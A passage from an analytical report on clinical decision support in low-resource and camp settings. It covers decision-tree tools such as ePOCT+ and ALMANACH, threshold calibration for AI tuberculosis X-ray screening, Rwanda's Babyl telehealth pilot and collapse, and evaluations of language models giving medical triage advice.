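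Clinicians must therefore have entered many answers without asking the question or examining the child. Some of these answers were probably sound, since a smiling, playing toddler is unlikely to have a danger sign. The tool also accepts an estimated breathing rate. But making a field compulsory ensures only that clinicians fill it in. They measured arm circumference, which was optional, in 65% of eligible children, more than twice as often as they counted breaths.

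The observers' study also reports that antibiotic decisions were appropriate for 82% of children with ePOCT+ and 51% without it. The researchers judged each decision against the clinician's own diagnosis, so if a clinician guessed the breathing rate and missed a pneumonia, withholding the antibiotic would still count as appropriate.

None of these studies found health workers entering false answers to obtain a particular drug. With ePOCT+ they had little need to, because they could add medicines themselves. In Rwanda, the tree had not proposed about a quarter of the antibiotics they prescribed. They also rejected about a quarter of its diagnoses.

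The same freedom weakened referrals. In Rwanda, ePOCT+ led clinicians to record a severe diagnosis, one that calls for referral, in 12–13% of consultations, up from under 1%. But they recommended referral in only 3–7% of consultations. Fewer than 15% of the referred children had been in hospital by day 7, and a better decision tree would not have brought the others there.

### ALMANACH after an insurgency

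The International Committee of the Red Cross helped bring ALMANACH to Adamawa State in north-east Nigeria, where health workers had fled or died in the Boko Haram insurgency. Most staff who see children in its clinics are community health extension workers with three years of training. Because of staff shortages, laboratory technicians sometimes see patients too.

Bernasconi and colleagues compared six clinics before the tool arrived and a year later. A senior doctor watched 404 consultations at the start. The later survey covered 424 children, 235 through observation and 189 through interviews with their caregivers. Health workers checked for at least one danger sign in 60% of the observed consultations, up from 37%, and counted breaths in 55% of the children with breathing problems, up from 26%. However, nearly three quarters of the children with a danger sign received no referral.

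Better examinations alone did little to change what health workers prescribed. Antibiotic prescribing fell only from 78% to 70%. In the second survey, the rate was 69% when health workers used the tablet and 71% when they did not, although, judging by the tablets' records, about 25% of children needed an antibiotic.

Results from other places vary widely. *Impact of digital clinical decision support on quality of care* reports that after seven health facilities in Somalia began using ALMANACH, prescribing fell from 58.1% to 16.0% and checks for danger signs rose from 1.3% to 99%. Observers were in the room and there was no comparison group, so everyday practice may have changed less. In Afghanistan, fewer than 30% of children received an antibiotic with ALMANACH, but most users were doctors under close supervision at only three centres. *Can the use of digital algorithms improve quality care?*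 reports that insecurity ended that project in December 2017.

Better rules can improve both prescribing and outcomes. *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* compared ALMANACH with a newer tree, an earlier version of ePOCT+, in a closely controlled trial of 3,739 Tanzanian children. The newer tree reduced antibiotic prescribing from 30% to 11% and clinical failure by 43% relative to ALMANACH. But *Impact of an electronic clinical decision support algorithm (eCDSA) on antibiotic prescribing* reports a recent Cambodian trial in which a tool with CRP tests and oxygen measurements had no effect on antibiotic prescribing, and health workers often disregarded its advice.

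Decision trees can also be poorly suited to local illnesses and tests. In Adamawa, 97% of the typhoid diagnoses were in children who also had a malaria diagnosis. Malaria can cause a false positive on the Widal test for typhoid, so many of these children probably did not have typhoid. Bernasconi and colleagues also blame an ambiguity in IMCI itself. When the malaria test is negative, IMCI recommends an antibiotic for an unidentified bacterial cause of fever, which a health worker who wants to prescribe one can read as permission.

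### Skipped consultations and lasting use

Adamawa later extended ALMANACH from 12 clinics to 398. Bernasconi, Ishaya and colleagues (2026) report in *Digital innovations and health information systems* that the project aimed for health workers to use ALMANACH in 80% of consultations, and that no clinic reached this target. From 2017 to 2021 the tablets recorded 116,018 malaria cases in young children, while the clinics' ordinary reports showed 233,548. The ordinary reports include babies under two months and contain errors, so the gap isn't an exact count of consultations done without the tablets. But the gap widened as the programme grew and supervision became harder.

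Even during the DYNAMIC trials, clinicians in Tanzania managed only 76% of enrolled consultations with ePOCT+, and average use in Rwanda was 70%. This was partly because some clinicians had to enter the same patient on the tablet, in an electronic record and in a paper register. Facilities with ePOCT+ in Tanzania also had computer problems on 7% of days and power cuts on 6%, although the project had supplied tablets, local servers and backup power where needed. Fourteen clinics in Adamawa never received ALMANACH because they had no internet connection.

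The evaluations in Tanzania, Rwanda and Nigeria did not measure use before and after the study team left, so they don't show whether use then falls, as many people plausibly expect. In the first group of Rwandan health centres, use stayed at about 75% for ten months while the team was still there.

Support during a study doesn't guarantee use either. In *Challenges of using e-health technologies to support clinical care in rural Africa*, Horwood, Luthuli and colleagues (2023) followed 15 South African clinics, each with one nurse trained on a computer version of IMCI. Every trained nurse received at least two mentoring visits and could phone for technical help. By May 2021, nine clinics used the tool for fewer than 10% of young children, while two used it for more than half. Use was low partly because the trained nurse was not always on duty. Nurses also described poor computer skills, slow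 consultations and heavy workloads. *Electronic Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (eIMCI)*, which reports the related trial, found no improvement in care. Nurses with the computer version were more likely than those with the paper version to prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic.

Health workers in Burkina Faso have used a similar tablet tool heavily and on a large scale. *Predicting malaria epidemics in Burkina Faso with machine learning* reports that those in participating clinics used it in 92% of children's consultations. Bernasconi and colleagues suggested in their 2019 study that the tool's built-in coaching and supervision might explain such high use. Yet Horwood and colleagues write that, in the trial there, health workers followed IMCI more closely than with paper but prescribed no better.

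Some evidence suggests that feedback can correct a particular habit. In 2017, data from the Adamawa tablets showed a measles outbreak that had not happened. Several health workers had been entering their consultations at the end of the day, with little attention to detail. The team insisted that they use the tablet while the child was present, and no similar incident followed. Coaching also changed clinicians' habits at Penda. But none of the studies here tested whether mentoring restores use after it has declined.

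### What a tree can guarantee

A decision tree gives the same advice whenever a health worker enters the same answers. An expert can read every branch before launch, and the advice changes only when somebody edits the tree. It cannot recommend a drug that isn't in it. People can word questions to a language model in so many ways that experts can only check a sample of its answers, and an update can change those answers. These are strong reasons to use a tree in a clinic without a doctor. Mistakes in a tree are also easier to trace, though each one affects every child who reaches that branch until somebody corrects it.

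The guarantee covers only the step from answers to advice. If a health worker guesses a child's breathing rate wrong, a decision tree and a language model can both give the wrong advice. Both also depend on the health worker to follow the advice.

Advocates of language models usually reply that a rigid tree covers only some of the problems patients bring. ALMANACH has no branches for babies under two months, or for fractures, wounds and burns. Penda's earlier trees had the same weakness, and even TRACE is limited to the rules its clinicians have written.

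ePOCT+ shows that experts can widen a tree considerably. Rwandan clinicians rarely added a diagnosis that it had not proposed, which suggests that it covered most of the children they managed with it. But they may also have put the tablet aside when a child's problem did not fit, and the records can't show how often that happened. Adults and pregnant women, who also come to a camp clinic, are outside both trees altogether.

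## Reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis without a radiologist

ALMANACH and ePOCT+ depend on what a health worker observes and enters. Software that screens adults for tuberculosis (TB) gets its input from an X-ray machine instead. A laboratory test then shows whether a person it flagged has the disease, so a clinic can check many of the software's answers without a radiologist. But programmes mostly test the people the software flags, so they see its false alarms but few of the cases it misses.

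TB is curable, yet it killed an estimated 1.23 million people in 2024. Ya Libnan's *AI is helping find the people the world’s deadliest infectious disease leaves* (2026) reports that by March 2026 AI-assisted screening was running in more than 22 countries where the Global Fund, an international health funder, supports TB programmes. X-rays are useful because many people with TB feel well. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* describes a survey in rural South Africa that confirmed TB in 99 of 9,914 people. Of those 99, 78.8% had no symptoms, so asking only about coughs and fevers would have missed them.

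### From X-ray to sputum test

Computer-aided detection usually works like this:

1. A radiographer takes a digital chest X-ray.
2. The software looks for abnormalities typical of TB and returns a score, from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1 depending on the product.
3. If the score is above a threshold that the programme has chosen, the person coughs up sputum, which is mucus from the lungs.
4. A laboratory machine tests the sputum for the genetic material of TB bacteria. The most common test is called Xpert.
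5. People who test positive start treatment.

The sputum test is the reference standard, and its result arrives in time to help the patient. A score of 60 from the X-ray software doesn't mean a 60% chance of TB, and the Stop TB Partnership warns that the same score from two products can mean different things.

Since 2021 WHO has recommended that computer-aided detection software may replace human readers in screening people aged 15 and older for tuberculosis. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rates the evidence as low-certainty. In June 2025 WHO approved six products after an independent evaluation by FIND, a diagnostics foundation in Geneva. In the announcement, reproduced in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), WHO keeps the age limit and reminds programmes to confirm a positive screen with another test before treatment.

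### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 adults, 200 of whom (2%) have TB. The table applies the error rates that Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues measured for one product, qXR, in South Africa (*Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, 2024). The $13 cost per sputum test comes from WHO's 2021 guide for programmes, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*.

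| Threshold | TB cases flagged | TB cases missed | People without TB tested | Sputum tests | Cost of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 161 | 39 | 2,254 | 2,415 | $31,000 |
| 0.32 | 174 | 26 | 2,920 | 3,094 | $40,000 |
| 0.18 | 181 | 19 | 3,695 | 3,876 | $50,000 |
| None (test everyone) | 200 | 0 | 9,800 | 10,000 | $130,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.32 finds 13 more cases for 679 more tests, or 52 tests per extra case. Lowering it further to 0.18 takes 112 tests per extra case. Finding the last 19 cases would take 322 tests, or about $4,200, per case. A programme with a fixed number of tests has to consider whether it would find more cases by testing more people with low scores or by taking the X-ray machine to another neighbourhood.

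The example assumes that the sputum test is always right. Its error rates also come from a sample that left out people with no symptoms whose X-rays looked clear to the survey's doctors, so the rates in an ordinary population would differ.

### Twelve products on the same X-rays

Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues ran 12 commercial products on the X-rays of the same 774 people, 258 of whom had TB. They first set each product's threshold to bring its recall (called "sensitivity" in medical papers) as close as possible to 90%. The best product, Lunit, raised false alarms for 32% of the people without TB. The worst, RADIFY, raised them for about 68% and flagged only 83% of the cases. When they set every threshold to 0.5, which some manufacturers recommend, recall ranged from 89% for one product to below 50% for two others.

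A threshold can also fail when a programme uses the same product in a new place. Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, tested CAD4TB version 7 on 12,890 X-rays from Dhaka, Bangladesh. A threshold of 50 caught 90% of TB cases. In the South African sample, the same version and threshold caught only 64%, and the threshold had to drop to 3 to reach 90%. Everyone in the Dhaka sample had symptoms, whereas 57% of the South Africans with TB had none. People with symptoms tend to have more visible lung damage, which probably explains much of the difference.

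Good software reads the X-ray image at least as well as many human experts. The Dhaka radiologists flagged 88% of cases and raised false alarms for 37% of people without TB. At thresholds that matched the radiologists' recall, CAD4TB version 7 and qXR version 3 raised false alarms for only 24% and 23%. In Viet Nam, six of 12 products performed on par with an expert reader, according to *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*. For a clinic without a radiologist, choosing the threshold is harder than getting the image read well.

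### When an update shifts the scores

Researchers often summarise a product's accuracy with the AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with TB gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Because the AUC depends only on how the software ranks people, an update that halved every score would leave it unchanged, but the old threshold would miss many more cases.

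Something similar happened in *CAD4TB software updates* (Fehr, Gunda and colleagues, 2023), which compared three versions of CAD4TB on the X-rays of 9,912 people in rural South Africa. The AUC barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.79 and 0.80, but the results at a threshold of 40 changed a great deal.

| CAD4TB version | People flagged for a sputum test | Confirmed cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.0% | 20 of 99 |
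| 6 | 45.9% | 11 of 99 |
| 7 | 10.3% | 33 of 99 |

A programme that moved from version 6 to version 7 and kept its threshold would miss three times as many cases.

Lunit's scores rose instead. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, compared two versions on 2,708 people in Viet Nam. At the old threshold, the newer version flagged 17 more tuberculosis cases but required 570 more sputum tests, an increase of 36%. Raising the threshold from 0.217 to 0.480 restored the old recall and nearly the old number of tests.

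The Lunit shift would soon become obvious, because the laboratory would run short of time and test kits. The CAD4TB shift is more dangerous because its visible effects, fewer tests and a higher share of them positive, look like good news. Fehr and colleagues complain that manufacturers keep the changes between versions secret, and call for regulation that would require disclosure.

A clinic can partly protect itself by keeping a few hundred old X-rays and running them through the new version before switching. If the share above the threshold jumps or drops, the scores have shifted, and staff can see this without knowing how to read an X-ray. But to choose the new threshold, the clinic also needs the sputum results for those X-rays. Fehr and colleagues consider it an open question whether such stored collections are enough or each update needs a new pilot study.

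### WHO's calibration study and its price

WHO's guide describes how a programme can find its own threshold. In the main design, staff X-ray everyone eligible for screening and test their sputum, whatever the score. They then enter the scores and test results into a free online tool, which shows the missed cases, false alarms and costs at every possible threshold.

The number of people needed depends on how precisely the programme wants to know the recall, s. For a margin of five percentage points either way, the study needs about

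1.96² × s × (1 − s) / 0.05²

people with TB. For an expected recall of 90%, that is 138. Where 2% of people have TB, staff must screen 138 / 0.02 = 6,900 people to find them. At $13 each, the sputum tests alone cost about $90,000. A laboratory that can run ten tests a day, 20 days a month, would need almost three years, and the manufacturer would probably have updated the software by then. A camp of 10,000 people may not even have 6,900 residents aged 15 or over.

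WHO also allows a case-control design, which needs X-rays and sputum results from only 276 people, 138 known to have TB and 138 known not to have it. Some of these records may already exist. But people diagnosed at a clinic are usually sicker than those whom community screening would find. A threshold that works for clinic patients may be too high to detect early disease, so WHO advises against using clinic records to calibrate community screening.

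### Setting the threshold by laboratory capacity in Manila

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper way to set the threshold, which Médecins Sans Frontières used in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila where a third of the people live in extreme poverty. Radiologists on site had already read 641 X-rays and sent 35% of these people for a sputum test. The team ran the same X-rays through CAD4TB, found that a threshold of about 27 would flag the same share, and started slightly lower, at 25.

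The laboratory could handle 30 such referrals a day, while the team screened up to 87 people. When the software flagged 37.5% of the first 88 people, the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later, the team found that only 7 of 473 sputum samples from people who scored 28 to 31 were positive, so it raised the threshold again, to 32. The team calculated that this change would have avoided 402 tests and missed 7 of the 340 cases found so far. The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have missed 88 cases.

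This method is practical, and the team found 633 cases among 14,739 people in a year. But software that matches the radiologists' referral rate may not refer the same people. The team also had resources that a camp may lack, including two more Xpert machines, technicians hired to run them, and a radiologist who could overrule the software and refer someone with a low score. Anyone with symptoms got a sputum test regardless of the score, a simple rule that a clinic without a radiologist could copy.

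Published evidence from refugee camps appears to be scarce, and Tondo is not a camp. WHO's guide cites an unpublished analysis of X-rays from migrants whom the International Organization for Migration had screened. *Current and Emerging Diagnostic Approaches for Tuberculosis in People Living with HIV*, a 2026 review, describes the software as promising for shelters and migrant populations. Refugees may differ from the people in existing studies in how common TB is, how many have had it before and how advanced it is when they reach the clinic, and all three affect the best threshold.

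### Children, people with HIV and people with past tuberculosis

The age limit excludes a large part of any camp's population. None of the 12 products in the South African comparison was licensed for children under 15, and Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues warn against applying their results to that age group. A clinic that runs a child's X-ray through the software will still get a score, but will have no good evidence of what it means.

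For people with HIV, the evidence is mixed but fairly encouraging. HIV can make TB harder to see on an X-ray, and WHO warns in its guide of more false alarms in this group. Most products in the South African comparison did somewhat worse for people with HIV, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Only 65 people in the sample were known to have both HIV and TB, so the comparison could have missed a real difference. *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control* summarises a study of 1,392 adults with symptoms in Lesotho and South Africa, 48% of whom had HIV. When set to catch 90% of TB cases, CAD4TB version 7 wrongly flagged 32% of those without TB, about the same as the best product in the comparison of 12. WHO also accepts a blood test for C-reactive protein, the marker that ePOCT+ uses, for screening people with HIV.

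Past TB is a bigger problem because it leaves scars that resemble active disease. At a threshold of 0.50, qXR raised false alarms for 63% of people with past TB and 13% of those without. Setting a separate threshold for people with past TB hardly helps, since Qin and colleagues found that reaching 90% recall in this group meant false alarms for 67% of them. A programme could therefore skip the software for this group and test everyone's sputum, which would take only about 50% more tests.

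Radiologists also have difficulty reading the X-rays of people with past TB. In Dhaka they raised false alarms for 62% of this group, nearly twice the rate among people without past TB. The newer version of Lunit raised the AUC for people with past TB from 0.67 to 0.73, still well below the 0.81 for those without. The sputum test is also less trustworthy for this group because it can remain positive for years after successful treatment, as Codlin and colleagues note. These patients still need a clinician's judgment.

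### Cases below the threshold

In the made-up programme with a threshold of 0.50, staff see 2,415 sputum tests and 161 cases of TB. They could see the same figures if 300 people had TB and the software had flagged only 54% of them. To tell the two situations apart, the programme would have to test some of the 7,585 people below the threshold, just as a clinic has to read some unflagged messages.

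The Manila figures have this gap. While the threshold was 28, the software flagged 2,608 of 7,994 people, and the laboratory confirmed 392 cases. If 1% of the other 5,386 had TB, the software missed about 54 cases and its recall was 88%, but if only 0.1% did, it missed about five and its recall was 99%. Carnimeo and colleagues report a recall of 96–97%, but only among people who scored above the threshold, so their figure doesn't account for cases below it.

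One staff member told interviewers they wanted to test people who scored below the threshold but had suspicious-looking X-rays, but said this would use up resources. Others accepted some missed cases because a patient whose disease progressed would probably come back. That is reasonable for one person with mild symptoms, but the person can infect others in the meantime, especially in crowded housing.

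Many accuracy studies have a similar gap. Kenya's national survey took usable X-rays of 61,848 people but tested the sputum of only 14.5%, so *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening* had to estimate the software's recall with a statistical model. In the Vietnamese programme that supplied the X-rays for the Lunit comparison, 30,135 people had an X-ray but only 3,231 had a sputum test, most of them because a radiologist had seen signs of TB. Cases the radiologist overlooked never entered the comparison. The Dhaka study is stronger here because its staff asked everyone for sputum, whatever the X-ray showed. A Ugandan programme took a middle course by asking everyone with a qXR score above 0.1 for sputum, according to *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds for chest x-ray-based tuberculosis*.

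Newer methods may make it cheaper to test low scorers. In March 2026 WHO recommended pooling sputum samples (Kohli 2026, *WHO recommends near point-of-care tests, tongue swabs, and sputum pooling*). A laboratory tests several people's sputum together and retests them individually only if the pool is positive. Pooling saves the most when few samples are positive, as among people with low scores. The same guidance allows tongue swabs for people who can't produce sputum, who made up 11% of those referred in the survey that Fehr and colleagues used.

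The sputum test also misses cases. Of the 258 South Africans with confirmed TB, 61 had no positive Xpert result but tested positive by culture, a slower test that grows the bacteria. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* followed 483 people who lived with someone who had drug-resistant TB. Routine sputum tests at the start found 7 of the 23 who already had the disease, and more thorough sampling found the rest. More than 30% of the people whom the software flagged but the routine test cleared were later diagnosed with TB. Some of them may have developed the disease after the test, but others already had it and the routine test missed it. A clinic that counts every negative sputum test as a false alarm will therefore overestimate how many false alarms the software raises.

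### Which other triage questions have a physical test

A few other questions in a camp clinic have a quick test that a health worker can learn to use.

| Question | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does a child with fever have malaria parasites? | Rapid test on a drop of blood | Whether another illness is causing the fever |
| Is a patient anaemic? | Haemoglobin reading from a finger prick | What is causing the anaemia |
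| Is a patient's blood oxygen low? | Pulse oximeter, a clip on the finger | Why it is low; readings can also be too high on dark skin |

Such tests can check an AI's advice as well as a clinician's, as the malaria and anaemia tests did in the Kano study. Measuring blood pressure is only a partial check, because a high reading can confirm that a pregnant woman with a headache is in danger, but a normal reading doesn't rule out every serious cause of the headache.

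Many of the most urgent questions have no such test. A health worker cannot use a strip or a clip to find out whether an unborn baby that is moving less is in danger, whether a newborn's fever is the start of a blood infection, or whether a child's cough needs an antibiotic. Blood cultures and ultrasound can help with some of these, but they need equipment, time and trained people. A text-message service has an even harder task because it can't test a woman until she reaches a clinic.

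## Testing medical AI before launch in Rwanda

An agency can test a medical AI before patients depend on it, even when no quick physical test can show whether its advice is right. The method matters, as two attempts in Rwanda show. In 2021 a telehealth company answered questions about its triage software, but its answers gave little evidence of how often the software was wrong. In a study published in 2026, senior doctors graded language models' answers to questions from community health workers. The models scored higher than local clinicians, but the study used complete written questions and involved no patients.

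### What the Chatbots RESET pilot asked

Babyl was the Rwandan arm of Babylon, a British digital health company. Patients dialled a short code on any mobile phone to book a call. A triage nurse phoned them back, and they then either spoke to a doctor or senior nurse or went to a clinic. The government signed a ten-year partnership with Babyl in March 2020. By July 2023 the service had 2.5 million registered users and was handling up to 4,000 consultations a day, according to *Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa*.

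Babyl later gave its call-centre nurses an AI triage tool. Lovell reports in *Babylon launches AI-powered triage tool in Rwanda* that the tool collected information about symptoms and helped the nurse choose the next step. Babyl's chief executive described this as "placing doctors' brains in the hands of our nurses", but nurses without a doctor's training were poorly placed to check the tool.

Regulation of such tools lagged behind their use, so Rwanda tried a voluntary framework, the World Economic Forum's *Chatbots RESET* (2020). It has ten principles, including safety, efficacy, data protection, accountability and transparency. According to ICTworks, each comes with recommended actions for developers, health care providers and regulators. The Babyl pilot in November 2021 covered only safety, accountability and transparency, leaving out efficacy, according to HTN's *Report on chatbot triage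 tool in Rwanda released* (2022).

The World Economic Forum's *Chatbots RESET Framework* (2022) presents the pilot as questions and answers with the provider. These answers can show, for example, who handles complaints and whether a nurse can overrule the software, but a company can describe its safeguards accurately without knowing how many emergencies its tool misses. Neither the Forum's summary nor HTN's account gives a figure for missed emergencies or false alarms, or mentions a comparison with physicians' judgments. Telemedicine ABC's *Building Equitable, Nationwide Healthcare in Rwanda*, a page on which former Babyl staff offer their services, cites the Forum's report as finding that nurses worked more efficiently and decided faster. That doesn't show that their decisions were sound, because nurses would also decide faster if they accepted bad suggestions without question.

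HTN quotes the conclusion that the pilot's lessons "reinforce the benefits of using the Chatbots RESET framework", which is more about the framework than the tool. The Forum was testing its own framework, and Babylon also had a reason to want a good result. One of its executives told INSEAD, a business school, that a big part of the company's story was showing investors its model could work everywhere.

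About a year after the pilot, researchers interviewed patients, clinic staff and Babyl's local agents for *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (2026). Heads of health centres said it was unclear who was accountable when problems arose. Clinic staff could not see Babyl's consultation records. "We don't know what the doctor prescribed or why patients were referred," one said. Telemedicine ABC reports that referrals included consultation notes, but the clinic staff are better placed to know what they received.

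These complaints were about the whole telephone service, not specifically the AI tool. Still, a clinic nurse who examines a referred patient is well placed to notice that the phone assessment underestimated the illness. Without the record, she could not tell whether the mistake came from the software or the person using it.

### When the supplier failed

Babylon made a net loss of $221 million in 2022, according to The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023). Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy* reports that a rescue deal collapsed on 7 August 2023. That day, Rwanda's health minister met the head of Babyl to draw up a contingency plan. Babyl said later that month that its services were continuing without interruption. They stopped around 7 September, according to a former employee cited by allAfrica.

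The ministry told people to go to their nearest health facility. If 4,000 consultations a day were spread evenly over Rwanda's 505 health centres, each centre would see about eight extra patients a day. The country could probably absorb that, though some centres will have received many more. A camp with a single clinic would have less spare capacity.

There appears to be no public account of who now holds the medical records from Babyl's platform. In 2020 the Rwanda Development Board announced, in *Government of Rwanda, Babyl partner to provide digital healthcare to all Rwandans*, that the platform would in time compile electronic records for a large proportion of the population. Rwanda has since turned to e-Ubuzima, a locally built record system that it aimed to have in all public health facilities by the end of 2025, according to TechCabal's *Rwanda hopes to ditch paper health records by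 December with e-Ubuzima rollout* (2025).

Accounts also conflict on whether the service kept running. *The Medium Matters* (Steiny Wellsjo, Gertler and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Rwandan company, Irembo, took over Babyl's operations in 2023 and that Babyl's share of outpatient consultations had grown to 25% by 2024. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda*, which has a co-author from Irembo, reports that the service halted in September 2023 while the system was being redesigned. Irembo may have taken over the system without keeping the phone service running, but that would not explain the 2024 figure.

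Depending on one supplier weakened oversight even before Babylon went bankrupt. A ministry will hesitate to suspend a company that handles about a tenth of the country's outpatient consultations, as Babyl did in 2022. If the company also holds the records, outsiders need its cooperation to check past triage decisions. Once it closes, there may be nobody left who can explain or correct those decisions.

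Good care did not protect patients from this risk either, as ICTworks points out. An agency can reduce the risk by requiring regular copies of the records in a format that other software can read, and by rehearsing what staff will do if the tool suddenly stops working. It needs to arrange both before the supplier is in trouble. Rwanda's minister was discussing a contingency plan one month before the service stopped.

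### Questions from 101 community health workers

In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of the advice, which the Babyl pilot apparently did not do. They recruited 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts and trained them for a day to describe a case fully: the patient's symptoms, the background, their own assessment, what they did, and what they wanted to ask a clinician. The health workers then used a phone app for three weeks to record questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language.

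Health workers submitted 7,143 questions. Nurses rejected 1,534 because they were inaudible, incomplete or in the wrong format. Linguists corrected the transcripts and English translations of the remaining 5,609. Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses then answered most of the questions, as if advising the health worker remotely. Five language models answered the same questions.

Six senior doctors graded the answers to 524 randomly chosen questions, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. They worked in two groups, each with two evaluators and a supervisor. They gave each answer from 1 to 5 points on 11 scales:

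- agreement with medical consensus, understanding of the question, knowledge and reasoning
- irrelevant content and missing information
- how severe any harm could be, and how likely
- clarity, fit with local conditions and freedom from demographic bias

When two evaluators differed by more than one point on an answer, they discussed it. The researchers dropped the 18 questions on which evaluators still differed by more than one point after discussion, which left 506.

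On the English questions, Google's Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56 points and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 4.53. Meditron, an openly available medical model, scored lowest at 3.99. Every model scored significantly higher than the local clinicians on every scale. Gemini outscored the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points, which puts the general practitioners' average at about 3.7.

In Kinyarwanda, Meditron's answers were unusable. The other four models lost only 0.15 points on average and still scored higher than the clinicians. This is encouraging for places where health workers do not write English. However, Kinyarwanda is the first language of a whole country, and a camp may need languages with far less written text to train a model on.

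### Why the models scored higher

The models' lead partly reflects how the clinicians wrote. Rutunda and colleagues note that the graders seemed to prefer structured, comprehensive answers to brief ones. General practitioners scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but only 3.38 for including everything important. They received a fixed $5.43 per answer, so they had little reason to write at length. Over the phone, a health worker could have asked about anything a short answer left out.

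The general practitioners had two to five years of experience, so the study compared the models with junior doctors. That comparison is reasonable for a clinic where the alternative is a junior doctor or nobody, but it doesn't show that the models' advice was safe without supervision.

A model can also have a high average score and still give a few dangerous answers. If five of a model's 500 answers were deadly, scoring those five 1 instead of 5 on the harm scale would lower its average by only 0.04 points. Whoever decides on a launch needs to know how many answers got the lowest harm scores, and needs to read them. Because the evaluators conferred, their final scores also can't show how often two doctors would disagree if they scored the same answer independently.

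Rutunda and colleagues estimate the cost of having experts check such a service in use. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asked one question every working day, and checking an answer cost a tenth of the $9.17 that the study paid its graders, the total would exceed $13 million a year. They conclude that the long-term solution is automated evaluation. But an agency could instead check a random sample of 300 answers a month. At the study's full price, this would cost about $33,000 a year, and each month's sample would very probably include at least one example of any type of error that occurs in 1% of answers.

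The models in the study are already dated, but the questions remain useful. Rutunda and colleagues gave the full set to the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, a government agency, so the government can use them to test an updated model or another company's replacement without relying on the supplier's own tests. The 524 graded questions are public and future models may have seen them in training, so the unpublished questions are a better test.

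### What has followed in Rwanda

Rutunda and colleagues cite a protocol for an observational study of language models with Rwandan community health workers, and say that field studies were under way. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* also announces similar work. Results do not appear to have been published yet.

The Gates Foundation, which funded the study by Rutunda and colleagues, is also backing a programme with OpenAI to bring AI tools to more than 50 Rwandan primary care clinics. Officials say the tools will assist nurses and clinicians, partly by reducing administrative work, according to Africa Briefing's *Rwanda to pilot AI healthcare in clinics*. High grades for advice to community health workers are only indirect evidence about these tools. The programme relies on outside backers, as Babyl did, so the clinics need to know who would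 run the tools and keep the records if that support ended.

### When people supply the facts

In the Rwandan test, nurses removed more than a fifth of the questions before any model answered. A service in daily use would also receive incomplete questions like the ones they removed.

*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes an experiment in which Bean and colleagues gave adults common medical scenarios and asked them to decide whether and where to seek care. They randomly assigned some participants to use a language model and others to use whatever they would normally consult. The models were accurate on their own, but much less accurate when participants described the scenarios in their own words. Some people left out important facts or misread the reply. The models sometimes gave too much weight to a single term, or gave different advice for similar symptoms.

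Community health workers know more about illness than most of the public, and those in Rwanda had been trained to use a format for reporting cases. That training might prevent some of these mistakes, so a programme that relies on the test's results should also provide it. The training would not help a pregnant woman who texts a chatbot herself.

Complete facts don't guarantee good advice either. In February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, published a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for the public. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes how the researchers wrote 60 cases and had three physicians decide how urgent each was. They presented each case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race or lack of transport, for a total of 960 conversations.

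The tool handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well, but understated the urgency of more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. It often told patients to seek care within 24 to 48 hours, Ranji writes. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting. Fixed rules like Noora's could prevent such mistakes. The tool's suicide warnings were also unreliable, appearing more consistently in lower-risk cases than when users described how they planned to harm themselves.

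The test shows that a fluent model can miss many emergencies even when it has the relevant facts. It does not show that ChatGPT Health fails half of all users in an emergency, because the 960 conversations covered only 60 cases and the result depends on how many difficult emergencies the researchers included. OpenAI may also have changed the tool since. ChatGPT Health's advice was more accurate when the case included vital signs or laboratory results, which is another reason for a camp clinic to measure blood pressure and oxygen before asking an AI.

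### A perfect safety score in Nigeria

*IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result for fever triage. It tested six language models on 200 artificial cases generated from statistics on 1,200 real visits to health centres in Oyo State, Nigeria. For each case, the models had to choose between referral within an hour, referral the same day and treatment at the health centre. None chose treatment at the health centre for any of the 100 emergencies, so all six received a safety score of 100%.

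That score is easy to achieve, because a program that always answered "refer now" would also get 100%. It would choose the correct level in half of the cases. Two of the six models almost never answered in the required format, and their unreadable answers counted as safe. The other four chose the correct level in 39% to 67.5% of cases.

Gabriel and colleagues did not measure over-referral, which means sending people to hospital sooner than they need or when they don't need to go at all. But only the 100 cases that were not emergencies could produce an over-referral, so a model with more than 100 wrong answers in total must have got some emergencies wrong.

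| Model | Correct | Wrong | Over-referrals, at most | Emergencies wrong, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 135 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
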